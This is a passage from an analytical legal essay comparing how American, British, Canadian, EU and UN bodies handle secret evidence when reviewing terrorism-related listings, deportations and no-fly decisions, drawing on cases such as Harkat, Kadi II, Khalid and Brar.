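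American law has firmer rules in other settings. The 1996 statute that created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court sets a minimum for how much a summary of the evidence must disclose, and criminal defendants have even stronger rights. But no court has given people on the No Fly List a similar minimum that a strong enough security claim cannot override.

### When a summary would reveal the source

Governments have a serious objection to requiring any minimum level of disclosure, because the details a person needs may also identify the informer. In Karim's case, the dates alone might do so. Fisher accepted that fuller letters in *Kashem* might have revealed the names of cooperating witnesses. Noël imagines an extreme case in which any summary would expose the source.

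Officials can often reduce the danger by choosing the details carefully. Karim needs to know the time and place, but not how the government learned them. If officials told him "the first half of June" or named a district instead of a town, he could still answer the charge with the wedding photographs. This is presumably why the European court asked for specific allegations but was willing to keep the evidence and its sources secret. This approach works less well for someone whose only good reply is that the informer is lying.

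Judges also have reason to check whether the danger is real. In *Harkat*, McLachlin told trial judges to be "vigilant and skeptical" about secrecy claims, and noted that Canadian courts had remarked on the government's tendency to exaggerate them. Canadian ministers must show that disclosure would cause harm, not just that it could. Some secrets will still pass any such test, and a court committed to a fixed minimum of disclosure must then decide what to do.

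Courts apply a disclose-or-withdraw rule, under which the authority must either disclose enough of the material for the person to answer it or stop relying on it. Criminal trials already had a similar rule. In *Jencks v. United States* (1957), the US Supreme Court held that a judge must dismiss the case if prosecutors refuse to hand over evidence that the defence is entitled to see. Under the 2005 British law on control orders, a judge could not force the Home Secretary to reveal secret material, but could bar its use against the person if the Home Secretary refused to disclose it.

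The problem was especially sharp in *Harkat* because the Canadian statute required judges both to keep the person reasonably informed and to withhold anything that would injure national security if disclosed, with no exceptions to either duty. Harkat argued that judges should be able to weigh one duty against the other and disclose some sensitive material when a person badly needed it. The Supreme Court of Canada decided that the constitution did not require this. When the two duties conflict, the minister must withdraw the material, and if too little is left, the judge must quash the certificate. This protects informers completely, but the government may lose its case as a result.

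Requiring a government to disclose its evidence sometimes ends the whole case. *Charkaoui II and the Value of Disclosure* recounts that in October 2009 a Federal Court judge, Danièle Tremblay-Lamer, quashed the certificate against Adil Charkaoui after the government withdrew key evidence to keep it confidential. She found that the remaining evidence could not support the certificate, but she did not find that he was harmless. Silber describes a similar outcome in Britain in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF*. AF and another man, AE, had complained that they did not know the gist of the case against them, and after the House of Lords ruled, the Home Secretary gave up both control orders instead of telling the men more.

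Critics of the rule point out that one of these people might have been dangerous. They are right, and the rule makes the problem worse because whether the state must let someone go depends on how sensitive the evidence is, not how convincing it is. A terrorist correctly identified by one well-placed spy may go free, while officials can keep holding a less dangerous man because the case against him consists of bank statements that anyone can read.

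Authorities that withdraw evidence from a hearing still know what it contains, and they can watch the person, look for evidence they are willing to disclose, or prosecute him for something else. But surveillance is expensive and less reliable than detention, so some risk remains. Evidence that nobody has been able to answer also looks stronger than it is, and some of the people who benefit from the rule will be innocent, like Karim, whom an informer mistook for somebody else. No one knows how many are dangerous and how many are innocent. Under the American approach, the government can keep restricting both groups, so innocent people may stay restricted to keep the evidence secret.

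## Can a security-cleared lawyer stand in for the excluded person?

A lawyer with security clearance could read the informer's statement and answer it for Karim, so that the court would not have to choose between exposing the informer and dropping the case. Britain has used special advocates in this way since 1997, and Canada and the United States have their own versions. These lawyers can argue that the government should disclose more and find contradictions that a judge reading alone might miss. But they usually can't ask the excluded person about what they have read, even in a case like Karim's, where only he knows the answer.

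### What a special advocate does

In a closed material procedure, a court hears part of a case without the person concerned, his own lawyers or the public. Parliament first created one for immigration appeals to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC). Before 2013, ordinary claims for damages had no such procedure. Under the rules described in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the former High Court judge Duncan Ouseley, ministers could keep sensitive documents out of a claim, but then neither side could use them. The government complained that it was paying to settle claims it might have defeated, and ministers described the choice as "justice through a closed material procedure or no justice at all." The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended closed procedures to civil claims in the High Court and above.

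The Law Officers, the government's senior legal ministers, appoint the special advocate. They also advise the ministers on the other side of the case, and Chamberlain (2026) recalls in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* that some early detainees refused to deal with their advocates at all. After a parliamentary committee looked into the system in 2005, the government agreed to let people nominate an advocate from a list of cleared lawyers, and nearly everyone now does.

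Suppose Karim has chosen a security-cleared lawyer. Until she sees the closed material, she can talk to him freely, and she would be wise to ask about his travels, his friends and anyone who might wish him harm. But he doesn't know which summer matters, so he may leave out what she needs. Once she has read the material, she can't consult him or his ordinary lawyers without permission. He can still write to her, but she can only acknowledge his letters.

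She then argues that the government could safely tell Karim more, perhaps because the information is already public or because a vaguer date would protect the informer just as well. If she succeeds, Karim can answer the newly disclosed material himself. She also contests whatever stays secret by questioning the government's witnesses in the closed hearing and making submissions to the judge.

The lawyer could seriously weaken the informer's statement, since she can spot the wrong age and the second-hand account as well as Karim could. But she won't know about the wedding unless he happened to mention it, or about the debt unless he named his former business partner when she asked about enemies. The obvious question is where he was in the first half of June, but asking it would tell him when he is supposed to have been at the camp.

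The security-cleared lawyer can ask the court for permission to put a question to the excluded person. Under an informal arrangement made in 2016, she can instead send her request to the government's lawyers and skip the court if they agree, according to the UK Government's *Closed material procedure* (2024). That is quicker, but either way the government may learn which part of its case she thinks is weak.

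*A. and Others* and *AF (No 3)* require a minimum of disclosure, which eases this problem because Karim can give her his alibi before she reads anything. In a case like Tariq's, where that minimum does not apply, she may have to guess what the excluded person would have said. She also represents Karim's interests without taking instructions from him, so if she drops an argument he would have wanted made, he can't overrule her and may never find out.

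Canada's special advocates do much the same job in security certificate cases. The judge appoints them from a list that the justice minister draws up, and the person can ask for a particular one. They too need permission to speak to the person after reading the secret file. In *Harkat*, the Supreme Court of Canada told judges to grant this permission generously, and to refuse only if the minister shows a real risk that the conversation would reveal something harmful. Putting that burden on the government helps, but not with a question like the one about June, because asking it reveals the secret.

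### What the advocates wanted changed

The 2013 Act required a review after five years, which Ouseley began in 2021. In their evidence to it, the special advocates reported a "marked improvement" since 2018 in the office that supports them. They asked for a rule that would let them set out a closed case in writing, including points that the excluded person could not know to make. They also wanted a full database of closed judgments, because some of these settle points of law and the paper copies in a London court library had done little to help lawyers consult them. Both sides therefore relied on what colleagues remembered of old cases. The government has been involved in nearly all of those cases, so its lawyers probably remember more.

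Ouseley concluded that the procedure was working broadly as Parliament had intended, and that most of the fears raised in 2012 and 2013 had not come true. His terms of reference excluded the question of whether Parliament should have created the procedure. His conclusion is therefore weak evidence on whether an advocate can make a hearing fair to someone who does not know the case against him.

He made 20 recommendations. In May 2024 the UK Government accepted most of them or said it already followed them. It promised to propose a rule on written closed cases and to build the database. It also agreed to formalise a confidential channel between advocates and the people they represent.

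The government rejected four recommendations. One of them, from Ouseley, was to let advocates attend settlement talks so that they could tell the government in private how they saw the case. The government replied that such talks are mostly about money and other open matters, and that an advocate might let a secret slip in an ordinary meeting room. But Ouseley had in mind private conversations with people who already knew the secrets, so that risk is smaller than it sounds. A claimant deciding whether to accept an offer also needs to know how strong the closed evidence is, and the advocate is the only person on his side who has seen it. The government agreed to keep the idea under review.

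The government also rejected Ouseley's proposal that secret witnesses in Northern Ireland provide written statements well before the hearing. This would have let advocates press for more disclosure and given the excluded person a chance to respond to it. The government objected that parties in civil cases there do not generally exchange witness statements in advance, so the change would disrupt far more than closed cases. It also rejected a rule on adding parties named only in the closed part of a case, saying courts already had that power, and it rejected rule changes to speed up cases about the Northern Ireland conflict.

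The government also disagreed with Ouseley about "taint checks". Before an appointment, officials consider whether the lawyer has learned anything in earlier closed cases that she might accidentally reveal to the person she is about to represent. Ouseley thought this reasonable but not always necessary, while the government insisted on a check for every appointment, even a lawyer's first. A lawyer's experience can count against her in these checks, but it also lets her notice when the government has treated two similar cases differently.

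### The papers in Rachel Toney's safe

An advocate noticed this in the case of Abu Faraj al-Libi, whom the United States has held at Guantánamo Bay since 2006. Al-Libi says the CIA tortured him in secret prisons before that, and that the British intelligence services MI5 and MI6 sent questions for his interrogators. He is suing the British government, and he nominated Tim Buley and Rachel Toney as his special advocates.

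Toney had already done the same job for Abu Zubaydah, who made similar allegations and settled his claim in July 2025. The closed files from his case were still in the safe at her chambers, the offices she shares with other barristers. She asked the government to collect some of them that July and again in November, but nobody came.

Al-Libi's lawyers thought the government was planning too narrow a search for documents. In closed hearings in November and December, Toney used the files to compare the plan with what the government had disclosed to Zubaydah's advocates. The government's own barristers also discussed the earlier disclosure, and nobody objected to her using the files. On 16 December Chamberlain, who was hearing the case, ruled in her favour on the scope of disclosure. Al-Libi could not have made the comparison himself, because the files were closed to him.

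MI6 had asked Toney in August to return the files, before she used them, but in December it became more insistent. A caseworker wrote that Toney was working on another case and "should not have access to that material". In January Toney explained that she wanted to keep the files until the next hearing, on 23 February, and might go to the judge if the government disagreed. A lawyer at MI6 replied asking her to return them immediately, and raised the possibility of reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator.

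At 2.08 pm on 20 January 2026, a security officer at the Government Legal Department, which represents ministers in court, emailed Toney to say that staff would come that day for the files, her notes and any digital copies. She replied at 2.31 that she was out and did not agree to anyone removing notes that she or other advocates had written, and asked them to come later that week. The officer had already left and did not see her reply.

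Three people arrived sometime after three o'clock: a security officer, an employee of the Special Advocates' Support Office, and a member of the legal team acting for the government against al-Libi. Staff at the chambers let them into the safe. They took the Zubaydah files and deleted the Zubaydah folder from Toney's secure laptop. They also took papers from her separate work for the tribunal that hears complaints about the intelligence services, but put them back on realising what the papers were.

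They sealed the files in tamper-proof bags, and Chamberlain accepted that none of the government's lawyers had read them. After the advocates complained to him, the government consented to an order on 6 February returning everything to the safe in time for the next hearing. The head of the department apologised for "a collective failure". But the government's barrister confirmed only in late March, when Chamberlain pressed him, that the government was not accusing Toney of doing anything improper.

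In his June judgment, Chamberlain found that MI6's new urgency "flowed directly" from her use of the files, but he did not find that its officers had acted for an improper purpose. They believed she was breaking the rules, and there were general security reasons for wanting the files back. The entry was not unlawful, because the chambers' own staff had allowed it.

He partly agreed with MI6 about the rules. The government had by then given permission for Toney to use the files, so he did not need to decide the question, but he gave his view because the question would come up again. An advocate may use closed documents only in the case for which she received them, unless the court or whoever supplied them agrees to wider use. Lawyers in ordinary litigation accept the same limit in return for their opponents' duty to hand over documents.

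Advocates have sometimes used what they learned in one case to show that the government was holding something back in another. Chamberlain said they could still do this, with the court's permission if the government refused, and that he would "certainly" have given Toney that permission. This seems a fair compromise, but an advocate has to notice a discrepancy before she can ask to use it. Chamberlain doubted that Toney could have made her arguments from memory. If officials collect files promptly at the end of every case, as they now have reason to do, advocates may notice fewer discrepancies.

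Chamberlain was more critical of how the staff had behaved. The support office is part of the Government Legal Department but is supposed to work independently of it. In Tariq's case the Supreme Court had rejected an argument that the two were too close, and Lord Mance expected that any failure to keep them separate would "at once be brought to light". Chamberlain held that only the support office's staff should collect material from advocates, and he called the presence of someone from the opposing team "glaringly inappropriate". He also thought the support office should have resisted the demand to collect the papers before the February hearing.

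The department's security staff had claimed that the department owned anything an advocate wrote about classified material and could take it back at any time. Chamberlain thought ownership was largely irrelevant. Legal privilege protects confidential messages that the person's ordinary lawyers send to an advocate. It is less clear that privilege covers the advocate's own notes on closed material, since she has no client in the usual sense. But Chamberlain considered it "grossly unfair" for the other side to use those notes or even see them. When a case ends, the support office should keep them securely or destroy them.

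The department was already reviewing its procedures, and Chamberlain put off deciding whether the court should do anything more until the department had produced new ones. The existing safeguards got Toney her papers back in time, but they worked because she was willing to complain while officials were discussing whether to report her to the people responsible for her security clearance. She is one of the most experienced special advocates in the country, and a less experienced one might have kept quiet.

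### The American removal court

In 1996 Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court to deport foreigners when the evidence linking them to terrorism is classified. Five federal judges serve on it alongside their ordinary work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026) explains the procedure. The Attorney General applies in secret to one of the judges, who must find probable cause that the person is an "alien terrorist" and that ordinary deportation proceedings would endanger national security. A public hearing follows, where the government must show that its case is more likely true than not.

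The government must also write an unclassified summary of any classified evidence it uses, and the judge must decide whether the summary tells the person enough to prepare a defence. If it does not, the government can revise it. If the judge rejects the revision too, the case normally ends. This disclose-or-withdraw rule is much like the European and Canadian ones.

Unlike them, it lets the hearing continue without a summary if the judge finds that the person's continued presence in the country and the provision of a summary would each probably cause serious and irreparable harm to national security, or death or serious injury. A permanent resident then gets a special attorney, who reads the classified evidence and can challenge its truth before the judge in private. The special attorney must not reveal the evidence to the person or their other lawyers, and can go to prison for doing so.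 Foreigners who are not permanent residents get no special attorney.

Under this exception, the person gets a lawyer instead of a summary, whereas in a British control order case the person received both. The American special attorney is therefore appointed only when the government has told the person least, which leaves the attorney with the least to work with. The exception also requires the judge to decide that someone is probably dangerous before that person has had a chance to answer the evidence. If a permanent resident received no summary, an appeals court can at least review the facts afresh.

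### The first case

The government did not use the court for thirty years. On 15 July 2026 it applied to deport Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old Afghan and permanent resident living in Fort Worth, Texas. Her son and son-in-law had pleaded guilty in connection with a planned mass shooting on Election Day 2024. Prosecutors had not charged her in those cases, but the Justice Department alleged that she had supported the plot, pledged loyalty to Islamic State and indoctrinated her children.

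At the first public hearing, on 30 July, Chief Judge Joan Ericksen had to ask the department's lawyer three times to explain the allegations in plain English, according to Beck's (2026) courtroom report in *Dispatch*. He eventually read out a summary only a few paragraphs long. He offered the accused woman's lawyers 177 pages of unclassified documents, but the department would not show them the classified evidence, even though at least one of them had security clearance.

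The lawyers were public defenders whom Ericksen had appointed to represent Haji Zada. Ericksen said she would presume that they could read the classified evidence unless the government gave her a "pretty strong reason" why not. She planned to follow the practice in criminal trials, where a defence lawyer with clearance can read classified evidence and keep advising the defendant without revealing it. This could have helped Haji Zada more than a British special advocate would, because her lawyers could still have asked her about her life after reading the file. The department's lawyer pointed to the exception that allows a hearing without a summary, and Ericksen told him to put his argument in writing.

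The department still refused to hand over the evidence without a court order. Her lawyers then asked for one, arguing that they would otherwise go "completely blind" into a hearing on whether to release her, as Law & Crime's *'Pillars of due process'* (2026) reported. On 10 August Ericksen postponed that hearing. She ordered the department to set out all the unclassified facts it relied on and to explain why showing the defence lawyers each classified item would be dangerous. The order seriously tested the secrecy claims, but Haji Zada had to wait in jail while the two sides responded.

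A claim is much easier to check when the government has disclosed it. The department said publicly that Haji Zada had signed a contract to sell the family house, and prosecutors in the criminal case had alleged that the men planned to spend the proceeds on rifles. Because the department had published its claim, a reporter could test it with public records. *A Judge Demanded More Info From the U.S. in a Secret Deportation*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, noted that property records showed the family still owned the house. Defence lawyers had also argued that the claim came from messages that her son-in-law later admitted were false. None of this clears her, since she could have signed a contract that fell through.

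On 11 September the department announced that it had deported her. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Attorney General submits first case ever to Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026), she had agreed, after consulting her lawyers, to accept the label "alien terrorist" and give up her residence. No court had ruled on whether the procedure is constitutional.

Her agreement reveals little about how strong the secret evidence was. She may have known the allegations were true. She may also have preferred leaving to staying in jail while a new court worked out its rules, especially since the government could have appealed rulings on classified evidence before the case ended.

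Some commentators saw promise in the court when the case began. In *239. The Alien Terrorist Removal Court*, law professor Vladeck pointed to Ericksen's first order, which sent the application back because it "could benefit from the opportunity for more thoughtful consideration." He thought the process too careful for the government to use it for mass deportations. Just Security's *How the Alien Terrorist Removal Court Could Be Good for the U.S* (2026) made a similar case by comparing the court with the immigration courts. Immigration judges work for the Attorney General, while the removal court's federal judges have lifetime appointments and are harder to pressure.

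*Trump Moves to Weaponize Decades-Old Alien Terrorist Removal Court*, a critical reply to Vladeck on the American Immigration Lawyers Association's website, argued that the administration's broad idea of terrorism made the court dangerous. Even the hopeful article in Just Security acknowledged that the legal definition can cover someone whose spouse or parent took part in terrorist activity within the last five years. The standard of proof is also lower than in immigration court, where the government needs clear and convincing evidence.

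The optimists have a good point about the judges. Ericksen questioned both the application and the secrecy, which an immigration judge who answers to the Attorney General might not have done. But the case ended too soon to show whether Haji Zada's lawyers would have been allowed to read the classified evidence.

Vladeck wants Congress to abolish the court or reform it substantially. He thinks the strongest constitutional objection belongs to people who have built a life in the United States without becoming permanent residents. They have substantial rights but no claim to a special attorney. If the government used the exception against one of them, judges would be the only people outside the government who could read the evidence.

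## What can a court do when it sees the secret evidence and the person does not?

When someone on the No Fly List sues the government, the judges usually read the secret file alone, with no special advocate to argue about it for the traveller. How well this protects the traveller depends on the standard the judges apply to the file, and American judges apply a fairly undemanding one.

### Saad bin Khalid's case

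Khalid is a US citizen of Pakistani descent who moved between the two countries as a child. In 2012, when he was 16 or 17, he went through extra screening when he flew from Pakistan to the United States, and FBI agents then asked him what he had done and whom he had known in Pakistan. By his account, officials searched and questioned him on every later trip to the United States. In 2019 he could not board an Emirates flight from Pakistan. He applied to DHS TRIP, learned that he was on the No Fly List and asked for the reasons.

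The answer came in a January 2022 letter, which put him among people who threaten to commit violent terrorism and are capable of it. Besides the unnamed terrorist organisation, the letter mentioned his candour in the 2012 interview about his "contacts and activities in Pakistan from 2008 to 2012," a period that began when he was 12 or 13. His lawyer sent his denials in March. In June the head of the TSA kept him on the list, citing "the totality of available information," and told him that officials had withheld some of it.

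Khalid asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the order and to let him see the sealed part of the record. That court's precedents allow judges to decide a case on evidence that one side has not seen, but only in "the most extraordinary circumstances." The government must claim a valid privilege, show a compelling security concern and first publish as much as it safely can. TSA filed detailed statements explaining why it had withheld law enforcement and passenger screening material. It made no specific argument about the classified documents, so Pillard and her colleagues read them and decided for themselves that the government had classified them properly. Her opinion does not discuss whether officials could have told Khalid more about those documents in a summary, a question Fisher had said in *Kashem* that judges should ask.

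### Evidence that is good enough, but may be wrong

The judges then had to decide whether the evidence justified the listing. By statute, they must accept TSA's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them. Substantial evidence is only what a reasonable person might accept as proof, even if the judges themselves are not convinced. Pillard added that their review of the facts is "highly deferential" in national security cases.

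A court may have to uphold a listing without deciding whether the allegation behind it is true. Suppose TSA keeps Karim off aircraft because of the informer's statement about the training camp. The informer has been right before, and he gave a place and dates. A judge might think the informer has probably confused Karim with someone else, but still have to uphold the listing because a reasonable official might have believed him. The official may have needed only a reasonable suspicion that Karim was involved in terrorism. The listing could therefore stand even if neither the official nor the judge thought the accusation was probably true.

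A judge who reads the evidence alone can still catch some mistakes. If TSA relied on Karim's presence at the camp in June, but its own file placed him in a London hospital that month, she would have to overturn the order. She can also look for forbidden motives. Khalid argued that the listing standards let officials consider race and religion. Pillard reported that the sealed record showed TSA had relied on permissible factors in his case, which Khalid could never have checked himself. But the judge has no way of knowing that Karim's wedding photographs exist, because they are not in the file.

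Khalid had the same difficulty testing his guess that the listing rested on statements by his estranged mother. He needed to know whether she had spoken to officials, what she had said and when. He might then have produced messages showing why they fell out, or relatives who remembered the events differently. Instead he could only attack her honesty without knowing whether she was a witness. Pillard replied that nothing he submitted made it unreasonable for TSA to believe the Threat Screening Center. Khalid also argued that the government had no current evidence against him, but Pillard's opinion does not reveal how recent the evidence was.

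### Who checks the Threat Screening Center?

If TSA is entitled to believe the Center, it is very important whether anyone reviews the Center's decision. Khalid had tried to get a court to review it by challenging both lists in one lawsuit, but a statute, 49 U.S.C. § 46110, was an obstacle.

Under that law, only a federal appeals court may "affirm, amend, modify, or set aside" a TSA order, including a final order keeping someone on the No Fly List. The law does not cover the FBI-administered Center, which alone controls the larger watchlist, so people must challenge the Center's decisions in an ordinary trial court. The trial judge therefore sent Khalid's No Fly claims to the D.C. Circuit and kept the watchlist claims, but later dismissed them.

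In *Khalid v. Blanche* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of Khalid's watchlist claims on the same day that it rejected his No Fly claims. Judge Henderson, writing for the majority, accepted that the watchlist had harmed him through searches at land borders and delays to his wife's visa. But everyone on the No Fly List must also be on the watchlist, so if a trial judge ordered the Center to take Khalid off the watchlist, he would come off the No Fly List too. That would undo TSA's order, which only the appeals court may do. Because the trial judge could not grant the remedy Khalid wanted, Khalid had no standing to sue.

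Pillard, who had written the ruling against him in the No Fly case, dissented in this one. When the appeals court reviews a TSA order, it has no power over the Center, so the majority's reading meant that "neither we nor the district court" could examine the underlying listing. She found this perverse because the Center makes the original decisions and TSA sees only part of its work. The Center may hold evidence that TSA never received, some of which might undermine TSA's conclusions. She also saw no real conflict between the courts. Removing Khalid from the watchlist would leave TSA's order with no effect, but the Center can do that itself at any time, as it did with Moharam.

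Henderson answered that Khalid faced only "an ordering problem." He could first get off the No Fly List through the appeals court and then challenge the watchlist in a trial court. He could go back to DHS TRIP the next time he had trouble travelling. Each of the Center's regular reviews also produces a new decision, which replaces TSA's older order. If he stayed away from DHS TRIP, he could sue over the Center's latest decision immediately, as Pillard herself had pointed out.

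The suggestion that Khalid start with the No Fly List was of little use to him when the D.C. Circuit made it, because the court had just refused to take him off the list. Suing over the Center's latest decision is a real option, and it makes the gap in review smaller than it first appears. Oddly, though, the DHS TRIP process through which a traveller learns the reasons for a listing also ends in the TSA order that shuts him out of the trial court for a while. Khalid filed his amended complaint twenty days after that order and learned nearly four years later that he had filed it too soon.

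In the two cases, the judges deferred to TSA, TSA relied on the Center, and no court reviewed the Center's decision. In *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals keeps U.S. citizen on “no-fly” list* (2026), Papers, Please! objects that TSA chooses the record the judges see and that nobody can question the witnesses at any stage. The site supports the Freedom to Travel Act, a bill that would remove section 46110's limits on who may review TSA orders. A trial judge could then examine the facts, but Khalid would still need a way to find out what he was accused of.

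### Making the authority prove a reason

European Union judges have put the burden of proof on the authorities. In October 2001, the US Treasury designated a Saudi businessman named Kadi as a terrorist. Days later, a United Nations committee added him to its sanctions list at American request, and the EU carried out the UN's decision by freezing his assets. EU judges ruled in 2008 that the EU had wrongly failed to give him reasons, so the European Commission sent him the UN committee's summary of its reasons, considered his reply and kept him on its list. That summary was the only evidence the Commission had.

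In *Kadi II* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an authority must show that its reasons are well founded, rather than requiring the person to prove them false. At least one reason must be specific, supported by evidence and enough on its own to justify the listing. Judges may ask for secret evidence, and the authority cannot use secrecy as a reason to withhold it from them. If the authority doesn't produce it, the judges decide the case on the evidence they have. If they agree that the evidence must stay hidden from the person, they must consider, as in *ZZ*, whether to give it less weight because the person could not answer it.

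The judges then took the five allegations against Kadi one at a time. One was that he had owned Albanian firms that passed money to extremists. The judges rejected it as too vague because the summary named neither the firms nor the extremists and gave no dates. The others were specific, and he had answered them in detail. He was accused of helping to run a charity that al-Qaeda had absorbed in June 2001, but he produced documents to show that it had stopped work by 1998. The Commission replied that a charity could stop work and still join al-Qaeda, but it had no evidence that this one had. He was also accused of owning a large share of a Bosnian bank where people might have planned an attack, and he pointed to auditors' reports that made no mention of such planning. No one could show that a militant leader's alleged statement about the charity was accurate.

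That left his decision in 1992 to hire a man with alleged links to Osama bin Laden. Kadi admitted hiring him but said he had no reason to be suspicious at the time. The judges thought this might have justified listing him in 2002, but that without further evidence it was too old to justify keeping him listed in 2008. They therefore upheld a lower EU court's decision to annul the listing. Under EU law, an annulled listing never legally existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained that annulment can help restore a person's reputation, which simply removing them from the list does not.

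The letter Khalid received might well have failed this test. Like the allegation about the Albanian firms, the "association with a known terrorist organization" came with no name, date or conduct. The 2012 interview is specific, but it was ten years old when TSA relied on it. The secret file may contain something recent and convincing, but EU judges could have considered it only in support of a reason specific enough for him to answer.

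Governments disliked the ruling for understandable reasons. Thirteen member states backed the appeal against Kadi, according to Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K’s trial*. They and the EU institutions wanted judges to step in only when an authority had made an obvious error. They also pointed out that countries often give the UN information in confidence, so the Commission could not show the judges evidence it had never received. The EU may therefore have to enforce a UN listing and then lose in its own courts because another government won't share its evidence. The judges in *Kadi II* had no secret file before them, so the case leaves open how strictly they would have reviewed one.

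### A judge with lawyers in the closed hearing

Canadian judges read the secret file, and lawyers can argue with the government about it in front of them. Bhagat Singh Brar and Parvkar Singh Dulai brought the first appeals under the Secure Air Travel Act of 2015 after officials stopped them from boarding flights in Vancouver. The appeals went to Simon Noël, one of the judges designated to handle security cases, who had also heard Harkat's case. The Act does not require special advocates, but Noël appointed two lawyers as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court, to do nearly the same job.

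In the Federal Court's *Brar v. Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2022), Justice Noël examined 16 allegations that Brar knew about and had been able to answer, although some of the information behind them stayed secret. Brar had received some passages that officials had first blacked out, and summaries of others. Noël compared both sides' evidence, judged its credibility and looked for independent corroboration. He concluded that 11 of the allegations supported a reasonable suspicion that Brar would fly somewhere to commit a terrorism offence.

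The government had also claimed that Brar might threaten transport security. Noël examined each ground separately, found nothing in the evidence to support this one, and ruled that part of the decision unreasonable. The mistake did not change whether Brar belonged on the list, so he stayed on it. But officials had to take the finding into account at their next 90-day review, when they could consider lesser restrictions on his domestic flights.

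Canadian judges also consider evidence that emerged after the government's decision. This would help Karim if he found his hotel bill only after officials had turned him down. But a man could also disprove every original reason for his listing and stay on the list for a new one. The two appointed lawyers complained that the government had added so much evidence that Noël was making a fresh decision instead of reviewing the government's.

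Judge Stratas rejected this in the Federal Court of Appeal's *Singh Brar v. Canada (Minister of Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2024). He reasoned that a listing is meant to prevent future harm, so judges should have the latest information. Much of the new evidence also responded to material from the two men and the appointed lawyers. He recognised that a government could abuse the rule by acting on weak evidence and adding more later, but he did not think this government had done so.

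Stratas approved of Noël's "robust, interventionist, non-deferential" role in making the process fair. But the government still only had to show reasonable suspicion. Close scrutiny can show that there are real grounds for suspecting someone without showing that he is guilty.

"Looking at all the evidence, close this case was not," Stratas wrote. The appointed lawyers read the whole file and did not argue on appeal that the evidence was too weak. That is some reassurance, but it does not prove that they thought the evidence was strong enough, since the Federal Court of Appeal would have overturned Noël's findings only for an obvious error that could have changed the result. Khalid has no such reassurance, because nobody who read his secret file had the job of finding fault with it.

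The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the two men's cases in February 2025, as Bronskill (2025) reported in *Supreme Court will not hear constitutional challenges of Canada’s no-fly regime*. The Act requires judges to decide these appeals "without delay," but Brar waited more than three and a half years from the government's decision to Noël's ruling.

### A reviewer who can only recommend

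EU judges could take Kadi off the EU's list but not the UN's. People on the UN sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State (ISIL) can apply to an Ombudsperson, an office that the Security Council created in 2009. Richard Malanjum, who has held the office since 2022, cannot order anyone's removal, but he can question the applicant directly, which an American appeals court does not do.

The UN Ombudsperson first spends about six months asking governments for information. He then has at least two months for discussions with the petitioner, whom he tries to interview face to face. In *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, Malanjum (2024) says he considers these interviews critical for judging credibility and worries that the UN's shortage of money will prevent some of them.

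Governments decide how much secret material the Ombudsperson sees. By September 2024 his office had 22 standing arrangements for access to classified information, but in the two cases it had completed over the previous six months, seven governments had not replied to him at all. He cannot compel them to reply. In 2012 Ben Emmerson, then the UN's expert on human rights and counterterrorism, criticised this weakness and objected that the Ombudsperson could not make the final decision, according to the Charity & Security Network.

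Malanjum asks whether there is enough reason for the listing today, not whether the original decision was right, and a national court's findings do not bind him. After a petitioner gives his side, Malanjum expects the governments that want the petitioner listed to respond with more than the published summary, or at least to explain why the summary is still valid. This gives them a reason to share evidence even though he can't force them to.

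If he recommends removal, the person comes off the list 60 days after the Security Council's sanctions committee finishes considering his report, unless all the committee's members agree to keep the listing or one of them refers the matter to the Security Council. As of early 2024, the committee had never overturned a recommendation, according to the United Nations.

Yassine Chekkouri's petition reached the committee in June 2023, and he was removed from the list in August 2024. Two weeks later he received Malanjum's report on him, with only the security-sensitive parts removed. Until the Security Council changed the rule in June 2024, petitioners received only a summary. Khalid, by comparison, has not seen the recommendation the Center sent to TSA about him.

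Malanjum is less independent than a judge. His office depends on the UN Secretariat for administration, and he says it still lacks full autonomy. He has also had to remind governments not to "influence or coax" him. The Security Council has extended the office's mandate only until June 2027, according to the United Nations (2024). The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Kadi II* that the UN procedure, despite its improvements, was no substitute for a court.

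### How much should judges defer?

The four systems differ most in who has to justify the listing, as the table shows.

| Reviewer | Who reads the secret material | Who has to show what | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US appeals court | The judges alone | The traveller must show that TSA's decision was unreasonable on the record | Change or set aside TSA's order, but not the Center's |
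| EU courts | The judges, if the authority produces it | The authority must prove at least one sufficient reason | Annul the listing |
| Canadian designated judge | The judge and any lawyers the judge appoints | The minister needs reasonable grounds to suspect, and the judge weighs both sides' evidence | Order the person's removal |
| UN Ombudsperson | The Ombudsperson, if governments share it | Governments are expected to answer the petitioner's account | Recommend removal, which normally takes effect |

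The usual argument for deference is that judges know little about intelligence. Pillard quoted an earlier ruling that courts have "limited competence" in national security. An analyst who has followed a group for years may see significance in a two-minute phone call that a judge would miss. A judge who wrongly lets a terrorist fly could also contribute to many deaths. Stratas similarly wrote that in this field "exactitude is elusive" and the stakes are "sky-high." But he was explaining why Parliament deserved some freedom in designing the law, not why courts should accept whatever officials conclude about one man.

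Expertise matters more for predictions than for facts. Predicting whether a man with certain contacts will turn violent requires knowing how the groups involved recruit and operate, and analysts probably know more about that than judges do. But judges decide factual questions such as whether he had those contacts every day, using witnesses who lie, misremember or repeat gossip. Noël decided such questions with a partly classified file and still protected the government's secrets. Closer review might not change many results, since Brar and Dulai both stayed on the list, but a judge would at least have weighed the allegations instead of asking only whether an official could reasonably have believed them.

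If Khalid is right about his mother, the case against him depends partly on how far to trust a parent who has fallen out with her son. Training in intelligence is not much help in deciding that. Khalid could have told the judges a lot about the relationship, but they could not ask him without revealing who had accused him.

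## How often did these remedies find and correct mistakes?

Stricter review matters most if officials often list people by mistake, and nobody outside government can count those mistakes directly. But the lawsuit that led to the first trial over the No Fly List showed how one mistake happened and how hard it was to find. Judge Brown cited the case in *Latif* as an example of human error.

### The boxes on an FBI form

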